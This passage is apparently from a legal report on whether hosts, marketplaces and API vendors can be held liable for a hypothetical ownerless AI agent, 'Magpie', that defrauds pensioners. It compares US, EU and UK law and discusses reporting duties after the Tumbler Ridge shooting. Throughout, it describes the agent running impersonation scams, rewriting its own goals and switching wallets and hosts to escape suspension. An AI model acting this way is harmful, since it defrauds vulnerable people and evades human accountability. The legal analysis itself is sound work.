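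For now, the trademark rule could give the real pensions helpline a better claim than the pensioners have. In *Louis Vuitton v. Akanoc Solutions* (2011), a federal appeals court upheld a host's liability for websites that sold counterfeit bags, after the host had ignored Louis Vuitton's notices, and set damages for trademark infringement at $10.5 million. If the helpline owned a US trademark that Magpie's website copied, it could send Magpie's host a similar notice. Any damages would go to the helpline, but removing the website would protect pensioners too.

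An ownerless agent raises a further problem, because a supplier can be liable for aiding a wrong only if someone committed it. Fraud requires an intention to deceive. Magpie's developer had that intention if they wrote the registry entry about defrauding pensioners. But if the developer in the earlier cleaning-products example had died before the agent turned to fraud, no person would have intended the fraud, and a court might find no wrongdoer for the host to have assisted. Federal criminal law partly closes this gap by punishing anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if they did it themselves. A host that only rented out a server would rarely meet that test.

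### Section 230

Even if a state recognises a claim, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act may block it. The 1996 law bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information somebody else provided. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024) describes the immunity as limited, because a service remains responsible for information it developed itself and for activities unrelated to other people's content.

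Courts have applied Section 230 broadly. In *Ricci v. Teamsters Union Local 456* (2015), a federal appeals court rejected a defamation claim against GoDaddy for hosting a union newsletter. The protection can apply even after someone complains to the provider. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), someone had advertised T-shirts with jokes about the Oklahoma City bombing on America Online (AOL) and listed Kenneth Zeran's telephone number. Zeran received death threats and repeatedly asked AOL to act. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred his claim that AOL had taken too long to remove the posts.

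The main exceptions cover federal criminal law, intellectual property, communications privacy and some sex-trafficking claims. A prosecutor could therefore charge Magpie's host with a federal crime, and the helpline could sue over its trademark. No exception would cover the bus driver's claim under state fraud law.

Section 230 would protect Magpie's suppliers unequally. The host has the clearest defence because the claim concerns a website. The marketplace could use Section 230 if the bus driver complained about the job listing, but less easily if he complained that it had arranged and taken payment for moving a stolen bank card. The API vendor has the weakest defence because its model wrote the emails, so the vendor may have helped create them. Justice Neil Gorsuch raised this possibility about AI-generated text at the hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a companion case to *Taamneh*, but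 the Court resolved *Gonzalez* without interpreting Section 230.

An agent with no owner also complicates the host's defence. The immunity covers information that another "person or entity" is at least partly responsible for creating or developing. Magpie's developer set the agent up for this purpose and so probably qualifies. The argument is weaker if an agent has been rewriting its own goals for years since its owner died. The host could then point to the company that trained the agent's model, but that company would probably reply that it had only supplied a tool. A court could also call the agent itself an "entity", which the statute does not define, but that would be an odd reading, because the law does not otherwise recognise software as an actor.

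If a court rejected all these candidates, the host would lose its immunity but would not automatically be liable, because the victim would still have to prove aiding and abetting or negligence. A host could then have less protection for an ownerless agent's website than for a human fraudster's, even if it knew equally little about both. This difference seems arbitrary to the host and might persuade a court to interpret "person or entity" broadly. But Section 230 leaves victims free to sue the author, which doesn't help them if there is no author to sue.

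### Negligence

A host can be negligent without knowing about the fraud or intending to help it. The bus driver would have to show that the host owed him a duty of care, that it acted carelessly and that its carelessness caused his loss. None of the three Supreme Court rulings settles when a seller owes that duty. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) notes that the gun statute ruled out a claim based only on negligence in Mexico's case, so the Court did not consider whether the makers had been negligent.

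Sellers often owe a duty of care to people they have never met. A carmaker that fits defective brakes may be liable to a pedestrian, because the danger comes from the car itself. Courts treat the seller differently when a customer deliberately uses a sound product to commit a crime, because American law generally does not require one person to control another, although there are exceptions.

One exception concerns dangerous items. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), a very drunk man bought a rifle and shot his former girlfriend. Florida's Supreme Court held that a shop could be liable for selling a gun to someone so obviously intoxicated. Another exception depends on a special relationship. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient told his psychologist that he intended to kill a woman, and later killed her. California's Supreme Court held that therapists may have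 a duty to take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim.

Both cases differ from Magpie's, even though its registry entry made the danger as plain as the patient did. A server is not inherently dangerous, as a rifle is, and a host that takes $5 from an unknown wallet has nothing like a therapist's relationship with a patient. The pensioners' losses were also purely financial, and courts are generally more reluctant to impose a duty of care for such losses.

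*Eisenberg v. Wachovia Bank* (2002) is closer to Magpie's case. A fraudster opened an account at the bank using the name of the investment bank Bear Stearns, and his victim wired $1 million to it. A federal appeals court, applying North Carolina law, held that Wachovia owed the victim no duty of care because he was not its customer. Banks must identify their account holders, so a host with no such requirement has a strong argument that it owes no duty of care to non-customers either.

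Foreseeability helps a victim's case, but it may not be enough. A registrar can easily foresee that someone might use a lookalike pensions domain for fraud. But in *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that gun makers owed no duty to people shot with illegally obtained handguns, partly because it feared unlimited liability. Courts also worry about making sellers responsible for customers they can't realistically supervise. A court may find even a foreseeable crime too remote from the sale, though this is less likely if the risk of that crime was what made the sale careless.

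If a court did find a duty, it could assess carelessness with a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if its burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss:

B < P × L

Suppose that reviewing an account costs a host $10, one account in 1,000 is fraudulent, and each fraud costs its victims $9,000. The expected loss per account is 0.001 × $9,000, or $9, so reviewing every account would not be worthwhile even if reviews caught every fraud. If someone complains about an account, and a tenth of such complaints are justified, the expected loss rises to $900 and a $10 review is worthwhile. Under this formula, a host can reasonably wait to review an account until it receives a credible complaint, but ignoring that complaint would be unreasonable.

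### Hosts that cater to criminals

A "bulletproof" host sells servers to criminals and promises to ignore complaints or help its customers evade the authorities. Victims seldom need to argue about the fine line between knowledge and intent, but many of these companies operate from countries where an American judgment is hard to enforce, so the US government often uses sanctions.

In July 2025, the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, blocked the property of Aeza Group, a hosting company in St Petersburg, and of its affiliates and four of its leaders. The Treasury said Aeza had served ransomware groups and the operators of password-stealing software, and had hosted an online drugs market. The order behind the sanctions covers companies that provide goods or services in support of serious cyberattacks from abroad. It does not require the government to prove in court that a company wanted the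 attacks to succeed.

Sanctions cut a host off from American customers, suppliers and payment firms, but they don't compensate its victims. The host may also reappear under another name. In November 2025, OFAC sanctioned Hypercore, a British-registered company, saying Aeza had used it to move infrastructure after the first sanctions.

The people responsible can face criminal charges if US authorities can reach them. In 2021, four men from eastern Europe pleaded guilty in Michigan to a racketeering conspiracy for their work at a bulletproof host. They had monitored lists of blocked internet addresses and moved customers to new addresses registered with false or stolen identities. This goes well beyond ignoring abuse complaints, and *Cox* would not protect it.

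### Three versions of Magpie's host

In the first case, Magpie's host knows nothing. Its software accepted the $5, nobody complained, and no employee has seen the website or the registry entry. An aiding-and-abetting claim would fail in any state that requires actual knowledge. The host was not wilfully blind either, because it suspected nothing. A negligence claim would probably fail for lack of a duty, and Section 230 would be another defence.

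In a second version, the host receives three complaints. One comes from a pensioner's daughter and includes Magpie's emails, a link to the website and a receipt for the stolen money. An employee reads it and concludes that the site is a fraud, but closes the complaint because dealing with it would take too long. Magpie pays for another month, and a week later the bus driver loses his $9,000.

Under the reasoning in *Cox*, the host only continued to provide a general service. But the facts are worse for the host than they were for Cox, because a household connection may have many users, while this server has one customer and the employee knows what that customer is doing. Sotomayor's approach and California's rule on actual knowledge would therefore give the bus driver a better argument. The timing also helps him, because his loss came after the host learned of the fraud, and the host could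 not have prevented an earlier one.

A recent copyright ruling also distinguishes ignoring complaints from responding to them badly. *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (Frankfurt Kurnit, 2026) reports that a photographer sent Twitter more than 100 notices about specific images and alleged that it did nothing. A federal district court let the claims proceed, noting that Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. The ruling was preliminary and assumed the photographer's account was true. It is also hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's statement that intent can be shown in only two ways.

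The bus driver's largest obstacle would be Section 230, because it protected the company in *Zeran*, which had also ignored specific complaints. He could argue that the host's wrong was renting a server to a known fraudster rather than publishing a website. But if the host could have avoided liability only by taking the website down, a court might well treat this as a publishing claim. He would have a better chance if Magpie also used the server for something other than publishing, such as storing stolen card details.

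In the third version, the host advertises "servers for agents that other hosts have banned", promises to delete complaints unread, and gives Magpie a discount for moving its pension scam there. These facts are close to those in *Direct Sales*, and they would satisfy the inducement test in *Cox* if the customer's wrong were copyright infringement. The servers' many lawful uses would answer only the claim that the host had tailored its service to crime. Section 230 would not stop a federal prosecution. It might not stop a private claim either, because courts can deny immunity to a service that materially contributes to making content unlawful.

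The result would be less certain if the host advertised only that agents could rent servers without an account or identification, as Conway Cloud did, because honest customers may also want privacy or convenience. A court can also judge one feature separately from the rest of a business. In another case that Frankfurt Kurnit describes, writers sued the chipmaker Nvidia over its toolkit for building AI models, focusing on scripts that allegedly downloaded a dataset containing pirated books. The court let the claim proceed because those scripts plausibly had no lawful use, even though the toolkit as a whole had many. Similarly, a host might be able to defend its servers but not a tool that automatically moved banned agents to new addresses whenever a victim complained.

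### Whether knowledge should be enough

If continuing to serve a known wrongdoer were enough for liability, anyone could put a provider at risk by sending it an accusation. Suppose a tenth of accusations are true, and a host must pay $9,000 for each true one it ignores. Keeping an accused customer would cost it $900 on average, while a $5-a-month server brings in $60 a year. The host would do better to drop every accused customer, even though nine in ten are innocent. Tech Policy Press' *The Supreme Court Finds Terrorism Cases Against Twitter and Google Lacking* quotes the Court's related warning in *Taamneh* that a broader rule would make communications companies liable for any kind of wrongdoing they knew about and failed to stop.

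Ochoa replies that the majority in *Cox* overlooked the difference between a product and a service. The maker of a video recorder has no further contact with the buyer after the sale, but a service provider has a continuing relationship with its customers, so it can learn that one of them is breaking the law and stop serving them. Record companies can sue individual pirates, although the Court accepted that this does little to reduce piracy. But the victim of an ownerless agent may have nobody to sue except the agent's suppliers, who may also be the only ones who can stop it.

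This reply is more persuasive for agents than for internet access. Cutting off a household punishes everyone who lives there, while suspending Magpie's server affects one anonymous customer, whom the host can ask for an explanation. A narrower duty could also reduce the danger of false accusations. A host liable only for failing to investigate a specific and credible complaint, and only for losses after it had had time to investigate, could keep a customer it honestly and reasonably believed was innocent. State courts could develop such a duty through negligence law, but they would still have to get around Section 230 when a website caused the harm.

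## Provider duties under European Union and UK law

European law already pressures hosts to act on specific, credible complaints. A host has a safe harbour while it does not know about a customer's wrongdoing, but can lose that protection if it learns of the wrongdoing and fails to act. The main rules are in the *Digital Services Act* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2022), which covers online intermediaries that offer services in the EU, wherever they are based. An American host with many customers in France must comply, but merely having a website that people in France can open does not bring a host under the Act.

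### The safe harbour for hosts

A hosting service stores information that its customers provide, at their request. Web hosting, cloud computing and file storage all qualify. Under Article 6, a host is not liable for this information if it meets either of two conditions:

- it has no actual knowledge of illegal activity or illegal content and, if someone claims damages, is not aware of facts that make the illegality apparent; or
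- once it has such knowledge or awareness, it acts expeditiously to remove the content or disable access to it.

General awareness that some customers commit fraud does not count. A warning sign can count in a claim for damages only if it makes the illegality apparent, which a detector's flag alone would rarely do.

As with Section 230, a host that loses this protection is liable only if the victim has a claim under national law or another EU law. A court can order a host to stop an infringement even if the safe harbour protects it from damages.

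A host that deliberately collaborates with a customer's illegal activity, including by advertising its service as suitable for crime, gets no protection. But according to the Act's preamble, making users impossible to identify is not enough by itself to show collaboration. A European host could therefore sell servers to agents without asking for a name and still keep its safe harbour.

Article 8 forbids governments from imposing a general duty on intermediaries to monitor what they store or to actively look for signs of illegal activity. France, for example, could not require every host to read its customers' files. A national law that made hosts check every customer's wallet against public registries of agents might also conflict with Article 8. A court can still order monitoring in a specific case.

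A host can still investigate voluntarily, and under Article 7 it does not lose its protection just for doing so, provided it acts diligently and in good faith. This reduces the incentive to stay ignorant but does not remove it, because a host that finds a fraud then knows about it and has to act.

### From notice to appeal

Every hosting service, however small, must give people an easy electronic way to report illegal content. Suppose a pensioner in Lyon loses €4,000 to Magpie, and her daughter finds the website. Articles 16 and 17 set out what happens next:

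1. The daughter submits a notice. The host's form must let her give the website's exact address, explain why it is illegal, add her name and email address, and confirm that she honestly believes the notice is accurate and complete.
2. The host confirms that it has received the notice.
3. The host decides what to do, in a "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner". It can use software to decide, but must tell her if it does.
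4. The host sends the daughter its decision and explains how she can challenge it.
5. If the host disables the website, it must give its customer a statement of reasons no later than the moment the restriction starts. This covers the facts, the legal or contractual ground, any use of automation and the ways to contest the decision.

A notice gives the host knowledge if a diligent host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. The European Commission originally proposed that any complete notice would count as knowledge, but the final law dropped this, according to *Fair Moderation Process* (Husovec, 2024), a chapter of a book on the Digital Services Act. A complete notice can leave the host unsure whether the content is illegal, as when a restaurant says a bad review is false. If the illegality is clear, even an incomplete notice can give the host knowledge.

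If the daughter wrote only that the website was a scam, that would probably not give the host knowledge. Her case would be much stronger if she attached Magpie's emails, a payment receipt and a statement from the real pensions helpline. A link to Magpie's registry entry, which is signed with the key to the wallet that paid for the server, would leave the host little to examine.

Even then, the Act does not require the host to remove the website. Husovec reports that lawmakers rejected such a duty because they feared that hosts would delete lawful material when in doubt. Lawmakers also set no fixed deadline, and member states cannot add one.

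A notice covers only the content it identifies, not later copies, which helps an agent that can republish a page within a minute. If the host took a day to process each notice, Magpie's website could stay online almost continuously, although the host could stop this by closing Magpie's account under its terms of service.

Article 14 requires a host to enforce those terms diligently, objectively and proportionately, and to consider its customers' fundamental rights when doing so. Permanently banning everyone flagged by a detector that is usually wrong would be hard to justify under this rule.

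The right to appeal is narrower than the right to reasons because Article 20 applies only to online platforms, which are hosting services that also spread information to the public at a customer's request. A platform must let both the customer and the person who sent the notice complain for free for at least six months after its decision, and it cannot leave the outcome entirely to software. Either of them can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, which normally has 90 days to decide but cannot bind the parties.

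Small businesses are exempt from these appeal rules. Web hosts and cloud companies are generally exempt too, because the Act treats them as infrastructure, not platforms. If a host shuts down a business's $5 server by mistake, the host must explain why, but the business may have to go to court if the host won't reconsider. Removing a website therefore remains the cheaper choice for many hosts, even though the notice rules are meant to protect innocent customers.

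### Suspending repeat offenders

Under Article 23, platforms must suspend customers who frequently provide manifestly illegal content, meaning content that a layperson would recognise as illegal without real analysis. The platform must warn the customer first, and the suspension lasts for a reasonable period.

The platform must consider how many illegal items the customer posted, what share of the total they made up, how serious they were and, if it can tell, what the customer intended. If an agent posted 40 errands on a marketplace and 30 obviously involved moving stolen bank cards, the platform would have a strong case for suspension. A large business with 30 illegal listings out of 30,000 might have made mistakes or failed to supervise its staff. Intention is usually hard to establish, but if an agent has stated its aim, the platform can use that statement as evidence.

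The rule works less well against an agent that uses a new wallet for each listing, because the platform may never connect the listings. The warning also gives the agent time to leave. Platforms can adopt stricter terms for serious crimes, so they need not always wait for a pattern.

Article 23 also requires platforms to stop processing complaints from people who frequently send manifestly unfounded ones. This could help if a competitor used an agent to send thousands of false notices about an honest business. The rule does not cover ordinary web hosts, but Husovec thinks they can take targeted measures against people who abuse their reporting systems.

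### How the Act treats Magpie's suppliers

The Act divides intermediaries by what their service does technically, so Magpie's suppliers would have different duties.

| Supplier | Likely status | Can knowledge end its protection? | Required procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrar | "Mere conduit", a service that passes information on or helps others to do so | Not by itself | No notice system or statement of reasons |
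| Host | Hosting service, but not a platform | Yes, if it fails to act quickly | Notices and reasons |
| Marketplace with public job listings | Online platform | Yes, if it fails to act quickly | Notices, reasons, appeals and suspensions, with the last two only for larger businesses |
| API vendor | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Stablecoin issuer and x402 facilitator | Probably outside the Act | No safe harbour to lose | None under the Act |

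The API vendor is the hardest to classify. *Between Search and Platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) argues that ChatGPT is a hosting service because it stores what users type and the customised chatbots they create. Verfassungsblog (2026) argues instead that generative AI fits poorly with the idea of an intermediary, which transmits or stores information from its users. The text of the Act supports a compromise. Article 6 might protect a vendor for the prompts it stores, but it does not cover information that comes from the provider itself, so it may not cover Magpie's emails, which the vendor's model wrote.

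The Commission took a third approach to ChatGPT on 31 August 2026, when it designated the service as a very large online search engine, which must meet the Act's strictest rules by January 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect the Commission's supervision to answer many of the remaining questions. The designation concerns a chatbot that people use and does not settle the status of model calls that a vendor sells to software.

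### When the customer is not a person

The Act gives a "recipient of the service" the right to reasons and appeals. A recipient must be a natural or legal person. They do not need an account, as the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, explains in *Who does the DSA apply to?* Magpie's developer could therefore qualify despite never registering with the host. An agent whose developer has died and which nobody else controls is not a recipient and may not be acting for one.

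Such an agent may have no right to an explanation. This changes little in practice, because a host owes a statement of reasons only if it has the customer's electronic contact details, and an x402 payment may not include any. The host also need not explain why it removed deceptive, high-volume commercial content, and the preamble gives bots as an example of how people spread such content.

The loss of these rights could matter more to people than to the agent. Suppose a host mistakenly removes a popular bus timetable website run by an ownerless agent. Nobody may be able to complain as the customer. Husovec notes that "affected recipients" could be read broadly to include people who use the removed content, but doubts that lawmakers intended this. On the broad reading, the host might owe an explanation to registered passengers whose contact details it had, but not to the agent.

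As under Section 230, the host's defence is less certain if no person is behind the content, because the safe harbour covers only information provided by a recipient of the service. Treating whoever launched the agent as the recipient would preserve the defence and the duties that go with it.

### Harm without a web page

The notice procedure works best when the person reporting illegal content can link to it. Suppose Magpie takes down its website and uses the server only to send emails and store stolen card numbers. A victim can see an email, and perhaps the internet address it came from, but cannot link to a file on the server.

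Under Article 6, a host that knows of illegal activity or illegal content can lose its safe harbour unless it removes or disables access to "the illegal content". Because this step covers only content, it is unclear what a host must do if it has good evidence of illegal activity but cannot find a particular item to remove.

The broad definition of illegal content partly fills this gap. It includes information that is illegal because of its connection with an activity, so stolen card numbers and scam emails on the server could qualify. Husovec adds that a notice about behaviour, such as repeated spamming, can identify the person responsible and give examples. The victim could send the host the internet address, the times and copies of the emails, and the host could then investigate the server. But if Magpie had encrypted its files, the host might still find nothing to remove.

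The host might also reply that it can only shut down the whole server. Under the preamble, action should be strictly targeted, and Husovec concludes that a host that cannot remove a specific item keeps its safe harbour if it tells the person who complained. This makes sense for a cloud company whose customer runs a forum with a million users, where a shutdown would silence all of them over one post, but not for a server with one fraudulent customer, where it would affect nobody else. A court could recognise this difference when deciding what the host was able to do, but the text does not make it explicit.

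Some harmful activity may not involve stored information. If an agent used its server to overwhelm a hospital's website with traffic, the hospital could argue that its claim concerned the traffic and that the Article 6 safe harbour therefore did not apply. If that argument succeeded, the host would lose the safe harbour but might still avoid liability under national law.

### Whether the AI Act covers sellers

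The EU's AI Act does not define "agent", but according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), agents meet every part of its definition of an AI system. ECIJA's *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026) reports that the Commission has since confirmed that the Act can apply to them. The Act's duties fall mainly on providers and deployers. It defines a provider as one that develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and a deployer as one that uses such a system.

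Under the EU AI Act, a business is an agent's deployer only if it uses the system "under its authority", so dealing with an agent is not enough. Short summaries of the law may encourage the common claim that it is. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 3*, for example, describes a deployer as any organisation that uses an AI system. Magpie's host sells the agent a server but does not choose its tasks, configure it or use its output. Pinsent Masons' *Agentic AI poses new challenges around online payments* similarly lists the merchant, payment firm, model developer and "deploying business" as four separate parties to an agent's purchase.

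A seller can still have duties because of its own AI, though these would not come from selling to someone else's agent. A marketplace that uses an AI system to screen job applicants is the deployer of that system, which the Act treats as high-risk. A host that offers customers a ready-made agent under its own brand may be that agent's provider.

Since August 2025, API vendors that develop their own general-purpose models have had to document those models and adopt a copyright policy. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. These duties might lead a vendor to monitor for large-scale fraud, but they do not require it to identify each customer. A vendor that only resells another company's model does not automatically have these duties.

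The rules are much more relevant to Magpie's developer. The AI Act prohibits the use of AI that exploits people's vulnerability due to age in ways likely to cause them significant harm. Since 2 August 2026, it has also required providers to design agents so that people dealing with them know they are talking to AI, according to AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents*. The Act can apply to a developer outside Europe if the agent's output is used there. These rules do not help a victim in Lyon identify the developer, and they do not shift the developer's duties to the host.

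### Platforms that leave up reported fraud

Under the agreed text of the EU's new Payment Services Regulation, an online platform that learns of fraudulent content and fails to remove it will be liable to any payment firm that has reimbursed the victims, according to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*. Vixio's *Revised EU Payments Regulation Package Moves Closer With Release of Draft Texts* describes the liability as covering large online platforms and search engines.

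McCann FitzGerald's *Payment Services Directive 3* reports that negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 27 November 2025. The Council circulated the final compromise text in April 2026. The Parliament's economic affairs committee voted on it on 5 May, according to Ecovis' *RegRally Insights* (2026). Companies will have time to prepare before the regulation applies.

Suppose Magpie advertises its fake helpline on a large social network. Somebody reports the advertisement, but the network leaves it up. A week later, a French pensioner who has seen it transfers €4,000. If her bank has to refund her, it could claim the money from the network, but the pensioner gets no new claim of her own.

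She would also need grounds for a refund. The regulation requires one if a fraudster impersonated her payment firm and she reports the fraud to the police and tells the firm, but Magpie pretended to be a pensions helpline. Ecovis describes another route for scam victims whose payment firm lacked adequate fraud prevention. If she sent stablecoins from a self-custodied wallet, there might be no payment firm to refund her and then claim from the network.

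Magpie's host would probably escape this liability because it is not a platform. The facilitator that relayed Magpie's purchases could argue instead that it provides only a technical service. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation on payment services in the internal market* (2026) excludes technical services from the definition of payment services if the company never possesses the money, but it does not treat payment initiation as a technical service. Whether a facilitator provides a technical service or initiates payments may depend on exactly what it does.

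### Bots under the UK Online Safety Act

The Digital Services Act does not apply in Britain. The *Online Safety Act 2023* instead regulates search engines and "user-to-user" services, through which one user can encounter content that another has generated, uploaded or shared. A marketplace with public listings could qualify. A company that only rents out servers probably does not, because people who visit a customer's website are not normally using the host's service. The Act also exempts email, which is Magpie's main way of reaching victims.

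Services covered by the Act must have systems to remove illegal content quickly once they know about it, and fraud is one of the offences they must prioritise. A service judges whether a post is illegal from the information reasonably available to it, taking account of its size and whether it relies on people or software. It must treat the post as illegal if it has reasonable grounds to infer that every element of an offence is present, including the mental element, and no reasonable grounds to infer that a defence would succeed.

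Fraud requires a dishonest state of mind, which a bot may not have. Section 192 of the Act therefore requires the service to consider the state of mind of the person who "may be assumed to control the bot". If the service knows who actually controls the bot, it must consider that person's state of mind instead.

If Magpie posted an advertisement for its fake helpline on a British forum, the forum could assume that somebody controlled Magpie and ask whether that person was probably trying to deceive pensioners, without having to find the developer. The lookalike domain name would support an inference that the person was, and the registry entry would make that inference very strong.

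This approach is more practical for ownerless agents than asking who their legal customer is, because the service can act against the content even if the assumed controller turns out to be dead. But the rule applies only when services judge content under the Online Safety Act. It does not give the victim anyone to sue, and Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, enforces the Act mainly through fines and orders.

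### Magpie's victims in Lyon, Ohio and Britain

If Magpie's host knew nothing about the fraud, it would probably not have to pay damages in any of the three places. The results differ if it received a detailed complaint, recognised the fraud and left the website online.

In Ohio, Section 230 would probably protect the host if the bus driver's claim concerned the website. In Lyon, the host would lose its safe harbour once it had enough time to act. The pensioner could then rely on France's general rule that people must compensate others for harm they cause through fault, including carelessness. She would not have to show that the host intended the fraud, whereas the US Supreme Court required intent for copyright claims in *Cox*.

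She would still need to prove that the host's failure caused her loss. If the host received the notice on 1 March and should have removed the website by 3 March, a payment on 10 March could support a claim, but one on 27 February could not. The host might argue that Magpie would have moved the website elsewhere and defrauded her anyway. That argument would be weaker if Magpie had needed several days to find another host.

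A British victim could be worse off than the one in Lyon. The UK kept a similar safe harbour after Brexit, and the host could lose it by ignoring the complaint. But English courts, like American ones, are reluctant to hold a supplier liable in negligence for a customer's fraud. If the victim had paid by domestic bank transfer, a claim under the bank reimbursement scheme would probably be more useful than a lawsuit against the host.

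## Reporting a dangerous customer and removing it everywhere

Refunds and lawsuits come after a victim has lost money. A provider that recognises a dangerous customer may do more good by telling the police, who can look for the people behind it, or the customer's other suppliers, who can stop serving it. The law requires reports to the authorities in some industries and for some crimes, but it rarely requires a provider to warn other companies.

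### Who must report

These existing duties differ in almost every respect:

| Duty | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | May the customer be told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US suspicious activity report | Banks, money transmitters and some other financial firms | Suspected crime involving at least $5,000 for a bank, or usually $2,000 for a money transmitter | Usually 30 days | No |
| Digital Services Act, Article 18 | Hosting services of any size | Suspicion of a crime that threatens someone's life or safety | Promptly | The Act does not forbid it |
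| US child abuse reporting law | Online communication, storage and computing services | Actual knowledge of apparent child abuse material or certain related crimes | As soon as reasonably possible | The law has no general ban |

A bank sends its suspicious activity reports to FinCEN. It has 60 days to file if it cannot identify a suspect, and it must also phone the police if the matter is urgent. The bank can still report when the principal is missing, because it can describe an unknown suspect and list the accounts or wallets involved. If the bus driver sent his $9,000 by bank transfer, the receiving bank would have to report it once it suspected fraud. Magpie's $5 payment for a server is far below the reporting threshold.

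Federal law protects banks from lawsuits over these reports and forbids them to reveal that a report exists, since a customer who knew about it could move the money. Secrecy is particularly useful against an agent, which could empty an account in seconds. Secrecy also prevents the bus driver from finding out whether the bank reported the person who received his savings.

Article 18 covers planned crimes as well as past ones. The host must inform the authorities of the member state concerned and give them all the relevant information it has, but it does not have to look for threats. Cheating pensioners out of their savings does not normally threaten their lives or safety, so a French host would not have to report Magpie's website. But it would have to report a message in which Magpie hired a man to threaten a pensioner at her home.

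American law requires online providers to report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a non-profit that passes the reports to the police. Providers do not have to search for the material, but large companies that knowingly fail to report it face heavy fines.

Outside such special cases, most American hosts and API vendors have no general duty to report a crime that a customer is planning. The federal offence of concealing a felony requires some act of concealment, so silence alone does not violate it. Ohio makes it an offence to knowingly fail to report a felony that has happened or is in progress, but not one that is only planned, and it is unclear how far the law applies to a host in another state. California requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report critical safety incidents, but these mainly involve catastrophic risks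 and loss of control over the models, not ordinary crimes by customers.

### What OpenAI saw before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. She killed two relatives at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. She was a human user of a chatbot, not an agent customer, but the case shows how a provider may handle a serious warning when no law requires it to call the police.

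O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether it broke the company's rules and whether to refer it to the police. According to CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic, the flagged conversations described scenarios involving gun violence. According to Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a law firm's critical account based on press reports, about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the police, but the company's leaders decided against it.

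The Republic reported after the shooting that OpenAI's threshold for a referral was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. The company concluded that the conversations did not show credible and imminent planning. Edelson adds that OpenAI worried an unannounced police visit could distress a young person.

The reviewers therefore had evidence that might suggest an aim, but apparently no clear statement of a plan. In June the attack was still eight months away, so it was not imminent. A test based on imminence suits emergencies, but it can miss a person whose plan is still forming. Magpie's registry entry is much more explicit than the conversations seem to have been, although the threat is to money rather than lives.

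The ban did not keep Van Rootselaar off ChatGPT. OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who returned, but found her second account only after her name became public. It then gave that account to the police.

Nobody can know whether an earlier report would have prevented the shooting. Diab points out in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* that the police already knew the shooter well. A report might have told them something new about guns, or it might have been added to a file that was not enough to justify intervention.

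### What changed afterwards

By the time of O'Leary's letter, OpenAI no longer required a user to mention the target, means and timing of an attack before the company would contact the police. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if the company found it today. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of returning users. These changes answer much of the criticism, but as The Next Web (2026) notes, they are voluntary, and OpenAI can reverse them at any time.

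Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised in a letter to the town for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to DW. By September, victims and their families had brought 37 claims against the company and Altman, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. The province also sued in September. It wants damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). The province alleges that Altman and other leaders overruled safety staff who had recommended calling the police.

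OpenAI has asked the federal court in California to dismiss the lawsuits, and its lawyers say any case belongs in British Columbia (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The company also denies that it has a psychotherapist's special duty to warn. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's count, ChatGPT refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These figures support OpenAI's claim that the model often behaved well, but they also suggest that its systems recorded many warning signs. They do not show how many of those signs came before the review in June 2025.

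On 3 December, the judge refused to keep the conversations entirely secret. OpenAI had relied partly on the Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law that limits when companies can disclose communications they carry or store for the public. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that the judge found OpenAI had not shown the law applies to ChatGPT.

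That finding could affect reporting too. The Act allows a company to give the government a customer's messages if it believes in good faith that an emergency involves a danger of death or serious physical injury. OpenAI's old threshold resembled this exception. If the Act covers chatbots, a vendor that reports a vaguer danger may need another exception, such as the customer's consent. If the Act does not cover them, the vendor is freer to report and has less excuse not to.

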